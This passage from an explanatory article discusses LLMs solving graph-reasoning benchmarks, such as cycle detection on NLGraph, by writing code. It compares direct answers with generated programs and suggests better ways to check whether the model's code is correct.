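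### When the model writes a program

Letting the model write code changes what the test measures. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.9% on NLGraph's balanced cycle task when it answered directly and 100% when it wrote a program. In Hu and colleagues' method, the model designs the algorithm from a description of the problem with the data removed, so the number of edges and the length of the text can't influence its choice of algorithm. A separate program then extracts the edges, and the finished code processes them.

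*Zero-shot Graph Reasoning via Retrieval Augmented Framework with LLMs* (Li, Jyothi and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with GPT-4o. The graph is stored in a database or in NetworkX, and the model writes code to query it. With NetworkX, the system answered all 400 cycle questions correctly, on graphs of up to 100 nodes. If the code fails or runs for more than five minutes, the system prompts the model to revise it. After three unsuccessful rounds, it prompts the model to answer directly, so a score from such a system can include some ordinary guesses.

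These scores show that the model can choose and write a correct algorithm, or at least call a library function that contains one, but not that it can follow edges through a text. Hu and colleagues consider designing an algorithm the more important skill and criticise systems that only learn which function to call, but a function call is enough for someone who just needs the answer.

Unlike a direct answer, a program lets anyone read the rule it uses. If the code compares the number of edges with the number of nodes, the shortcut is visible. Accuracy is a less reliable check. Li and colleagues found that some of the generated code for other tasks was wrong and solved certain test graphs only by coincidence. If one program answers all 500 questions, the test evaluates only that program, so the usual margin of error for 500 separate answers is little help in estimating how often the model writes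 correct code. It would be more useful to have the model write the program many times and run each version on awkward cases: an empty graph, a long ring, a triangle among separate nodes, and a line next to a ring.
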